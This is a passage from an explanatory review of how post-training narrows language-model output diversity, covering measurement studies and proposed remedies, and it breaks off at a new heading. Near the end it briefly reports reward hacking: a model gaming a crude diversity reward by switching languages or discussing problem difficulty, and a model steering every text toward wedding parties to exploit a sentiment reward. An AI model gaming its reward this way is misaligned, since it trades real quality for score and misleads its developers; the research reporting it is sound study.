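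$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The table below applies both measures to 16 kitten names, treating different names as completely unrelated.

| Answers | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 16 times | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Luna 15 times, Milo once | 0.13 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Luna 8 times, Milo 8 times | 0.53 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 different names | 1 | 16 | 16 |

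A simple count gives one stray "Milo" the same weight as eight, while the Vendi score gives a rare answer little weight.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) supplement the embedding measures with one for wording and one for logic. The wording measure counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and corrects for length, because longer texts contain more of them by chance. The logic measure uses a classifier to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. Its score is near 0 when the answers imply each other, 1 when they are logically unrelated, and more than 1 when they contradict each other.

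### The 2022 dispute

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher who writes as janus, drew attention to sameness in OpenAI's models by comparing text-davinci-002, which was tuned to follow instructions, with the pretrained model davinci. When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it kept replying that there was no one answer to the question, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it usually favoured 97, 33 or 42, depending on the prompt, and gave its top choice a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly across the numbers, with a slight preference for 42.

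Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense because absurd tokens gained probability along with sensible alternatives. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of an answer and let the model continue, the model usually returned to almost the same ending.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but corrected the post after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. According to a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of SFT. When the reply's author tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, the preference for 97 disappeared. The reply also compared the entropy of pretrained and tuned models, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over the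 possible next tokens. Across four prompts, the pretrained models did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned ones.

The reply suggested the KL penalty as a possible reason, since RLHF usually includes one and SFT usually does not. The reply also weakened one of janus's examples, a story that kept ending with the narrator walking out. Davinci, the pretrained model, wrote some version of this ending in six of ten attempts at a low temperature.

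The reply had weaknesses too. Its author acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published shortly afterwards, showed a case of RLHF making a model's probabilities more extreme. A commenter objected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, because a model can have many choices of next word and still tell the same story. For example, if a model picks randomly between two synonyms at 20 points in a story, there are about a million possible wordings, but all of them can end with a wedding.

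Karouzos and colleagues later measured a similar gap on creative writing. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 for a pretrained model to 0.80 for its final reasoning version, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues, 2024) also found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level variety and the variety of whole answers differently.

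The dispute showed that a model can become very repetitive without RLHF. It could not show which stage of training matters most, because the two posts compared finished models whose training OpenAI had only partly described.

### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

In an early controlled study, Kirk and colleagues examined SFT, reward modelling and RLHF in turn. RLHF reduced variety compared with SFT, both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts. In Kirk and Mediratta's conference slides, the example SFT answers have openings such as "Could you help", "I'm thinking" and "So what is", while the example RLHF answers all open with versions of "Please help me".

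According to the slides, RLHF also improves generalisation, meaning performance on inputs unlike the training data, so its loss of variety does not make SFT the better method overall.

### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues separated the training stages further, using 13 published versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They gave each version 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics, creative writing and contested topics. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6. For versions that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers.

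One version is the pretrained model. The other 12 belong to three lines that start from it:

- **Think** (three versions) learns to reason by imitating about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs follows, then reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** (three versions) starts from Think after its SFT stage. It imitates another 2.2 million examples from more sources, without written reasoning, and then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
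- **RL-Zero** (six versions) skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

All the reinforcement learning used automatic checks rather than a reward model trained on human preferences, so the results do not show how much variety the last stage of ordinary RLHF would remove. DPO is the stage closest to training on human ratings, but a GPT model judged some of the Instruct preference pairs.

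| Embedding distance, as % of the pretrained model's | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The average effective number of distinct answers in 16 samples fell from about 3.4 for the pretrained model to about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. On school mathematics, Think ended at 1.3, so 16 samples gave little more variety than one.

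The two lines went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's early loss to its SFT examples, which came from only two models. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training versions with more or fewer teachers. The Instruct line's figure for SFT includes the loss it inherited from Think. Its own SFT stage raised variety from 38% to 62% of the pretrained level, so SFT can restore variety as well as remove it.

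DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. But on school mathematics, DPO increased Instruct's variety, raising its distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.078.

RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning barely harms variety, because most of these models had not improved much. They solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time.

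A longer RL-Zero run on programming raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 1.6% to 66.5%. Its answers there were slightly more varied than the pretrained model's. The amount of variety preserved also depended on the type of check. Averaged over all tasks, checks on whether an answer followed instructions preserved 99% of variety, and checks that ran code preserved 88%.

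Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning. They report that this recovered no variety, and conclude that the loss is in the weights rather than the answer format. The distance did stay low on most tasks, but when the final Think model summarised Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the pretrained model's 0.353. The summaries also got worse, beating the reference summaries 13% of the time instead of 38%, so the recovered variety may be largely new mistakes.

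### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Training is meant to remove some variety. A model that gets a sum wrong in ten different ways is more varied than one that always gets it right. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured distance twice, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones.

Suppose the distance over all answers falls by 0.20 and the distance over correct answers falls by 0.10. Half of the loss is then reduced variety among correct answers, and the other half comes from removing wrong ones.

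| Task | Genuine narrowing, as share of the loss |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 83% |
| Three mathematics tests | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Under 10% |

The pretrained model failed nearly every HumanEval problem on the first attempt, so most of the variety lost there was among failed solutions. On IFEval, most of the loss was among answers that already followed the instructions.

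The exact percentages are less certain than the order of the tasks. The paper's figures for the final Instruct model give about 91% for IFEval, 62% for MBPP and 10% for HumanEval. The measure also requires at least two correct answers to a prompt. The pretrained model probably produces these mainly on easier problems, so the before and after figures may cover different sets of problems.

When a model's correct answers become less varied, repeated sampling is less useful. Taking the most common of 16 sampled answers to each school mathematics problem raised the pretrained model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, this voting lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception.

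Creative writing has no correct answer, so the split does not apply. The stories' Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for both finished models, yet the AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. A site that publishes a thousand of these stories therefore gets a much narrower collection, even though the individual stories are better. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety.

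### Finished models compared with people

The comparisons between training stages use pretrained models as the standard, which are not necessarily as varied as people. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from 20 chat models with answers from eight of the paper's authors on 100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle". The benchmark also includes 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

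The team counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A new plot counts, and the same plot with new names does not. A classifier trained on the team's own labels made this judgement, and its main reported agreement with people was 79%. Ten answers at a temperature of 1 gave these averages:

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
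| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 2.49 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 |

In the paper's examples, GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car of 2023 five times out of five, while the eight people named eight different cars. Asked five times to roll an imaginary 20-sided die, GPT-4o gave 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair 20-sided die fall within five consecutive numbers only about 1% of the time.

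Smaller models were often more varied, but some of that variety was poor. The team therefore computed a second score, in which only a new kind of answer earns points and later answers count less because the user may have stopped reading. With *u* for an answer's quality from 1 to 10, it is

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1 - p}{1 - p^{10}} \sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}\, u_i \quad \text{(counting only answers of a new kind)}$$

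The patience *p* is the chance that the user asks for another answer, which the team set at 0.8. Ten equivalent answers of quality 8 score 1.8, and ten different ones score 8. The smallest Llama scored 2.81 and the 70-billion-parameter model 2.87, although they differed greatly in how many distinct answers they gave. The two-billion-parameter Gemma model scored highest, at 4.63.

When the three models the team tested further could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, all three roughly matched the variety of the human answers. The models could therefore give varied answers but rarely did so otherwise. The human comparison group was narrow, just eight colleagues at one university, so the gap with people in general is probably larger than the paper shows. The models are also old, and none of these comparisons shows which training stage caused the lack of variety.

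*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found highly similar answers to open-ended prompts across a wide range of model families and sizes, according to Karouzos and colleagues.

### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for similarities among poems written for different prompts. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had 19 models write the prompts so that no single wording would dominate, and collected 1.13 million poems from 16 open-weight models.

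Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other common words and phrases were concentrated in particular model families. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

The models also used many rhyming words only rarely. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 published poems. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and makes up a larger share of all rhymes.

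Matthews and Hamilton tested only finished models, so they could not show how much of the pattern comes from training on ratings.

### Stories, stage by stage

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, examined fiction written by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model at different stages of its training. They took human stories from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a self-publishing site, cut each one off partway, and had four versions of the model each continue it five times. They then compared the continuations with the original endings.

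For *New Yorker* stories, SFT removed the most variety across stories, while DPO removed the most among continuations of the same opening. Across stories, the spread of writing styles was 6.0 times the human level in the pretrained model, 0.84 times after SFT and 0.49 times after DPO. Among five continuations of the same opening, the spread fell to 83% of the pretrained level after SFT and to about 40% after DPO. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks changed little in either case.

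The pretrained model received only the raw story, while the later versions received a chat instruction to continue it, so part of the change at the SFT step may come from the instruction. DPO's effect on variety within a prompt is clearer, because the models before and after DPO both received the instruction.

Li and colleagues also measured variety inside each story, which is separate from both looping and sameness between answers. They classified the emotion of every sentence:

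| Share of sentences (%) | Human | Pretrained model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| Neutral | 29 | 13 | 45 |

Their figures show that training moved the model past the human level, from melodrama to flatness. The figures do not support their claim that the final model ended farther from human writers than the pretrained model was. The final model is closer to them on conflict and surprise, and about equally far off on neutral sentences.

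Training also made the three sources harder to tell apart. The share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the human collections but by only 3.3 points between the final model's continuations of them. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the stories felt flatter.

Measures of wording can miss similarities in story structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories became more alike in their emotional arcs and types of opening even under training methods designed to preserve variety. Keeping the stories' embeddings far apart may therefore still produce differently worded stories with similar structures.

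### When one viewpoint takes over

A model that favours one viewpoint by default can still be useful if it adopts another on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether models keep this ability through training.

They used questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values lead to different but reasonable answers, such as whether to put the group or the individual first. They then trained models to favour one side, using SFT, DPO or RLHF. In their usual setup for DPO and RLHF, they always labelled the chosen side as the preferred answer. Actual ratings are more mixed, so the experiment shows what one-sided ratings can do rather than what ordinary training usually does.

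The models soon chose the trained side on questions they had not seen, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when told to. With DPO and RLHF, the decline was larger when the KL penalty was weaker. The models' ability to choose the other side in a multiple-choice question declined before their ability to argue for it in their own words.

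Most failures did not look like refusals, and the models became increasingly unable to tell which of two answers expressed the other viewpoint. The team then briefly trained the most affected Llama models on questions of this kind. Their abilities to recognise a viewpoint and to adopt it both rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers stayed mostly on the side favoured by the earlier training. The questions were worded similarly to the final test, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a similar task.

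## Why training concentrates on a few answers, and methods that counter it

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why training concentrates on a few answers, and each suggests a different remedy. All the remedies share a risk, because making answers more varied means giving probability to more kinds of answer, including some that raters may have scored low.

### Near-ties and the starting model's bias

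Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a prompt and 49% prefer another. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two scores differ by only 0.04. A policy that maximises its average score still gives the first answer every time, so a split of 51 to 49 becomes 100 to 0. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) start from this example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model almost completely ignores the minority. The proportions can matter to users. In another of their examples, a restaurant chain's choice between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

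The KL penalty prevents the jump to 100% but, through the odds rule, adds a bias towards the starting model's preferences that even a perfect reward model would not correct. Suppose 60% of people prefer *A* to *B* and β = 1. If the starting model favours *A* by 80 to 20, the odds of *A* are 1.5 × 4 = 6, and the policy gives *A* 86% of the time. If the starting model favours *B* by 80 to 20, the policy gives *A* only 27% of the time, although most people prefer it.

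Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from a starting model, a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. The model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are responsible, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. The imbalance reflects the probabilities of exact texts more than the model's opinions. A one-word answer recommending tea is much more likely than any particular paragraph recommending coffee, but the model may still recommend coffee just as often, in many different wordings.

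Their remedy changes the penalty. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* sets out, subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding two bonuses:

$$-\text{KL} = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$$

The first bonus, the entropy, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The second rewards text that is likely under the starting model. Xiao and colleagues keep the first and drop the second. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to *e* raised to its score, so if people prefer one answer to another 60 to 40, the policy produces the two in that ratio. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing the KL divergence with a related measure of distance would not remove the starting model's bias. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) recommends trying such measures in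 training with automatic checks. Both can be right, because a different measure could make a policy less narrow without making it match people's preferences.

Without the second bonus, the model immediately began producing bad text again. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is 100 if the model typically gives each token a probability of one in 100. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was about 7 with the KL penalty and 2,344 with the new penalty, and the output no longer read like human writing. Nonsense can dominate despite low scores because there is so much more of it. Suppose a thousand sensible answers score 5 and 10²⁰ nonsense strings score −5. Each sensible answer is about 22,000 times as likely as each nonsense string, but the nonsense strings together are trillions of times as likely as the sensible answers together.

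The team therefore used the pure entropy bonus only where the starting model's probability exceeded a threshold α, and the ordinary penalty everywhere else. A whole answer almost never has a probability as high as 0.3, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter Llama model at β = 1.

| | KL penalty | Conditional matching, α = 0.3 |
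|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The mismatch, measured as the KL divergence between the policy's split and the reward model's split over pairs of answers, fell by 29%. But the entropy fell too, so by that measure the answers became less varied. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates the policy on text above the threshold. The average length never rose above 257 tokens in any of their runs, probably because many answers ran on until the software cut them off.

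Perfect matching would also preserve some low-rated answers by design. If 10% of raters prefer "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the matched policy outputs "Sydney" 10% of the time, however long training lasts. Xiao and colleagues therefore want to use matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

### Likelier answers receive larger updates

An exact training step changes an answer's logit by its probability times its advantage. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying by probability lets more probable answers crowd out equally good ones.

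Suppose answers *A* and *B* score 1 and answer *C* scores 0, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average score is 0.8, so *A* and *B* both have an advantage of 0.2. The push on *A* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the push on *B* is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so *A*'s lead over *B* grows although they have the same score. The next table applies the equation from Sinha and colleagues to this example with steps of size 1.

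| Training steps | A (score 1) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| About 60 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| About 570 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

They conclude that collapse onto a single answer is inevitable, whatever exploration method or penalty developers use. The table supports part of this conclusion, since *B* loses two-thirds of its probability while training removes only *C*. Making a low-rated answer rarer can therefore reduce variety by itself.

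The advantage of *A* and *B* always equals the probability of *C*, so the drift slows as *C* becomes rarer, but *C* fades so slowly that the drift never quite stops. If *C* were gone, or if all three answers scored the same, every advantage would be zero and exact training would change nothing. The equation therefore does not support the claim that equal scores are enough to cause collapse. Any further narrowing would need small differences in score, or an inaccurate baseline that pushes up whichever answer the policy happens to sample.

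The equation describes training without a KL penalty, and adding one also changes the result. Under the odds rule, the ideal policy keeps *A* and *B* at their starting ratio of 5 to 3. The penalty pulls the policy towards that ratio, and in the third row of the table, a β of about 0.02 would balance the drift. DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001 would be too weak to balance it even in the last row.

The remedy of Sinha and colleagues is to divide each answer's reward by the answer's probability. With *R* for the sum of all the rewards, the push on an answer's logit becomes

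$$r_i - \pi_i R$$

In the example, *R* is 2, and the pushes are 0 on *A*, 0.4 on *B* and −0.4 on *C*. Training settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means 0.5 for *A*, 0.5 for *B* and 0 for *C*.

The software estimates the probabilities by counting how often each result appears among the answers to the same prompt. If eight of 16 answers give the same result, its share is 0.5 and its reward doubles. A minimum share, such as 0.2, keeps the reward for a rare result from growing too large.

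The team tested the method on a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, using puzzles with many known solutions. The table shows the share of all valid solutions that the trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with divided rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect diagrams that fit some data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit some observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

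The method needs groups large enough to show which answers are common. With four answers per group, the model found only 17.6% of the diagrams.

The team reported how many valid solutions the model found but not how many invalid ones it wrote, so these tests do not show whether wrong answers came back. Wrong answers scored 0, so in theory they get no probability. If *C* scored 0.1 instead of 0, it would permanently keep a probability of about 5%. Adding 100 to every score would make all three answers about equally likely. The method therefore suits automatic checks better than reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no natural zero. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater variety can preserve low-quality answers if the reward does not penalise them enough.

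Counting also fails when no two answers are identical. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a crowding value, which measures how closely other answers surround each one, based on distances between lists of numbers that represent the answers. If two answers in a group of three are identical and the third is very different, the crowding values are about 2, 2 and 1, and the rewards for the two identical answers are halved.

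They tested this on a task in which a policy picks a point on a square with four equally high reward peaks. GRPO put all its points on one peak, while the new method put between 23.6% and 25.8% on each. The average reward fell from 6.96 to 4.59, although more than 99% of points stayed in the rewarded regions. So the policy still almost always avoided bad points, but it chose more mediocre ones on the slopes around each peak.

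### When the ideal policy is itself narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a narrow policy is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better optimisation only brings the policy closer to that solution.

Under the odds rule, with β at 0.001, even a score difference of 0.1 all but eliminates the lower-scoring answer. Answers with equal scores keep their starting ratio, so training never helps a correct answer that started out rare catch up with an equally scored common one.

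Choosing a better β does not solve this. In one of the paper's examples, two good answers score 0.75 and 1, and the starting model gives the first about 6.7 times as often as the second. The ideal policy gives the first answer more often when β is above 0.13 and the second more often when β is below it. The two appear equally often only when β is near 0.13, and another pair of answers would need a different value. In a small experiment, a larger β preserved more of the high-scoring answers but also left more probability on low-scoring ones.

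The two accounts predict different results when scores are equal. The ideal policy of GX-Chen and colleagues keeps *A* and *B* at 5 to 3, while the equation of Sinha and colleagues gives *A* more and more of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the case of equal scores by training a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The ideal policy can explain the runs that ended on 1 only if the starting model gave 1 nearly every time, and it cannot explain any run that ended on 2, so something in the training process, such as drift or noise, must have contributed. Drift explains better than the narrow target why a policy drops answers that score the same, though the narrow target is the best explanation for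 why it drops answers that score slightly lower.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the scores so that the ideal policy gives all good answers the same probability. Answers below a quality threshold keep their scores. Every answer *y* above it gets

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where *z* is the good answer in the batch that the starting model finds most likely. With β at 0.1, *B*'s score rises from 1 to 1.051, which is just enough to cancel *A*'s head start. The score of *C* stays at 0, and the ideal policy gives it about one time in 100,000, so the method does not bring back answers that the scores correctly mark as bad.

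The bonus removes a protection against errors in the reward model. Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a bad answer above the threshold, and the starting model gives that answer once in 10,000 attempts. Under the ordinary penalty, that answer stays much rarer than an equally high-scoring answer that was common from the start. With the bonus, the ideal policy gives it as often as it gives the best answer.

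In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with the new scores gave both numbers about equally often. The results for chat were less clear. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on real user prompts with a reward model, then counted distinct answers on NoveltyBench. The starting model averaged 4.01, GRPO 3.96 and RLOO 3.88, while two versions of the new method averaged 4.14 and 4.62. The margins of error were about 0.25, and GRPO and RLOO had lost little variety for the new method to recover. Every method reduced embedding distance below the starting model's. A second reward model, not used in training, rated the new method's answers higher on average than GRPO's and RLOO's, but an average does not show how often very bad answers appeared.

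### Raters who prefer typical text

The scores themselves may favour common answers. The 2025 work that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, points to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), that work showed that biases in preference data reduce variety.

A small bias can have a large effect. Suppose raters add 0.1 times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability to its true quality *q*. If two answers are equally good and one is ten times as typical, this raises the chance that a rater prefers the typical one only from 50% to 56%. The ideal policy under the KL penalty becomes

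$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 0.1/\beta}\; e^{\,q(y)/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, so the starting ratio of 5 to 3 between *A* and *B* becomes 25 to 9. At β = 0.01 the exponent is 11, and *A* becomes about 275 times as likely as *B*. Dividing rewards by frequency or cancelling the advantage *A* gets from the starting model would weaken this effect, but would not make the ratings fairer.

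Verbalized Sampling changes the request without changing the model. The user asks for five kitten names with a probability for each, instead of a single name, and software can then pick one according to those probabilities. Asking for one name invites the most typical answer, such as "Luna", but a list that repeated "Luna" five times would be strange, so asking for a list encourages variety.

In tests, similar prompts helped but had limits. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked chat versions of Qwen and Llama models for several different stories in one conversation. The stories varied more than those from separate requests, but less than those from the pretrained models. Another method is to have the model invent a random string and use it to choose an answer. In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the same model produced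 16 different shades of blue in 100 answers with this method and 18 without it.

Asking for a list can also bring back low-rated answers, because the model must go beyond its first choice. If it gives five different answers to the question about Australia's capital, at least four are wrong. Asking for a list therefore works better for open requests, such as those for names or story ideas, than for factual questions.

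### Narrow example answers

Springer and colleagues look for the cause of this concentration in supervised fine-tuning, before any ratings are used. They argue that the example answers teach the model both how to reply and what to reply about. Learning how to reply is useful, but the examples cover far fewer subjects than the pretraining text, so the model also learns to write about a narrower range.

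They tested this with 2.5-billion-parameter models and sets of about 200,000 children's stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more varied stories wrote more varied stories. In other experiments, training on more examples made the output less varied. Larger models fit the examples more closely, which may explain why larger chat models often give more uniform answers than smaller ones.

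One remedy separates choosing a subject from writing about it. Before pretraining, an existing language model adds short labels to each passage, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" and "ACTION: departure". The new model learns to write the labels first and then matching text. The example answers used in SFT also have labels, but training ignores the model's errors on them, so the model keeps the range of labels it learned in pretraining. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes labels and then a story to match.

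The team classified stories by features such as location, genre and main character, and measured their variety with entropy. For the largest model, entropy was 8.56 before SFT, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 after SFT with the labels, so the labels recovered about 85% of the loss. The model trained with labels averaged 62.3% accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. Most of the gain in variety disappeared when the model did not write the labels before its answer or had not seen them in pretraining, so developers cannot easily add the method to a finished model.

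The accuracy scores do not rule out a return of poor writing. In one published example, a fairy tale moves from a soaring crime rate to a decline in the medical field and then to a change in "the geographical context". An AI judge rated the stories as highly as equally or less varied ones from ordinary SFT, but the models were small and had no RLHF training. The method could also make ratings less effective at discouraging unwanted subjects. Its SFT stage does not change how the model chooses labels, so if pretraining taught the model to choose a bad subject, a later stage would have to correct it.

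### Rewarding variety and quality together

Other methods add variety to the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce one called DARLING in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier identifies which have essentially the same meaning. An answer's variety score is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by its variety score.

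Suppose four jokes each have a quality score of 6, and two of them use the same pun. Those two each differ from two of the other three jokes, so each gets 6 × 2/3 = 4, while the other two get 6. The average is 5, so training makes the repeated joke less likely and the others more likely. If one of the unusual jokes had a quality score of 1, its reward would be only 1, so a bad answer still gets a low reward even if it is different. This multiplication works only with positive quality scores. With a score of −6, the repeated joke would get −4 and the unusual one −6, which would favour the repetition.

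The table shows results for two Llama models trained on 10,000 real user prompts. It gives how often GPT-4o preferred their answers to a reference answer, with a correction for length, and how many of ten answers to a NoveltyBench prompt were distinct. DivPO is a variant of DPO that uses the most unusual good answer as the preferred one.

| | 8B: wins (%) | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: wins (%) | 70B: distinct answers |
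|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9 | 5.28 | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 80.4 | 4.26 |

DARLING restored the variety that quality-only training had removed, and its answers also won more often. Part of the gain came from a separate change, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which by itself raised the smaller model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. With the division left in, DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers. This fits the earlier point that the division magnifies differences between equally good answers.

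Average quality rose, which suggests that low-rated answers did not return in large numbers. On a set of hard prompts, however, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and quality-only training won 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

Bad answers did return with a cruder measure of variety, which counted the four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer in the group. On competition mathematics, the model learned to raise this score by switching languages or writing about how difficult the problem was. This model got 22.5% of problems right on the first attempt, compared with 23.4% for quality-only training and 26.9% for DARLING.

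*Forty Shades of Blue* describes a method called MoDA that guards against such tricks and also lets users choose when they want variety. During training, the system prompt assigns the model a role identified only by a number, such as "You are role 3". Six roles answer each prompt, and each answer earns a variety reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five, so the model learns to answer differently in each role. Without a role number, it gives a single ordinary answer, which suits factual questions.

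An answer earns the variety reward only if its quality score reaches a threshold, which depends on five answers from the starting model:

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - s_{\text{average}})$$

If those five answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 2. Another part of the reward depends directly on quality, and the system subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and broken formatting.

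With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average embedding distance between answers was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model named 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. Its average score on seven tests of general ability rose by 10.3 percentage points.

The threshold still allows fairly poor answers. In the example, an answer that scores 2 earns the full variety reward, although four of the starting model's five answers scored at least that high. The threshold excludes only answers worse than nearly everything the starting model wrote, so removing ordinary low-rated answers depends on the separate reward for quality.

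## Habits that training spreads when the reward model is wrong

All the methods described so far depend on the reward model, or another source of scores, to rate bad answers below good ones. If a bad habit gets high scores, the same training that reduces low-rated answers spreads the habit. It keeps recurring until developers correct the scores, even if users dislike it and mark it down. It can also appear in answers to unrelated prompts, which makes those answers more alike.

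*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case from OpenAI. Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually high, and the model learned to steer towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

### When the score rises and quality does not

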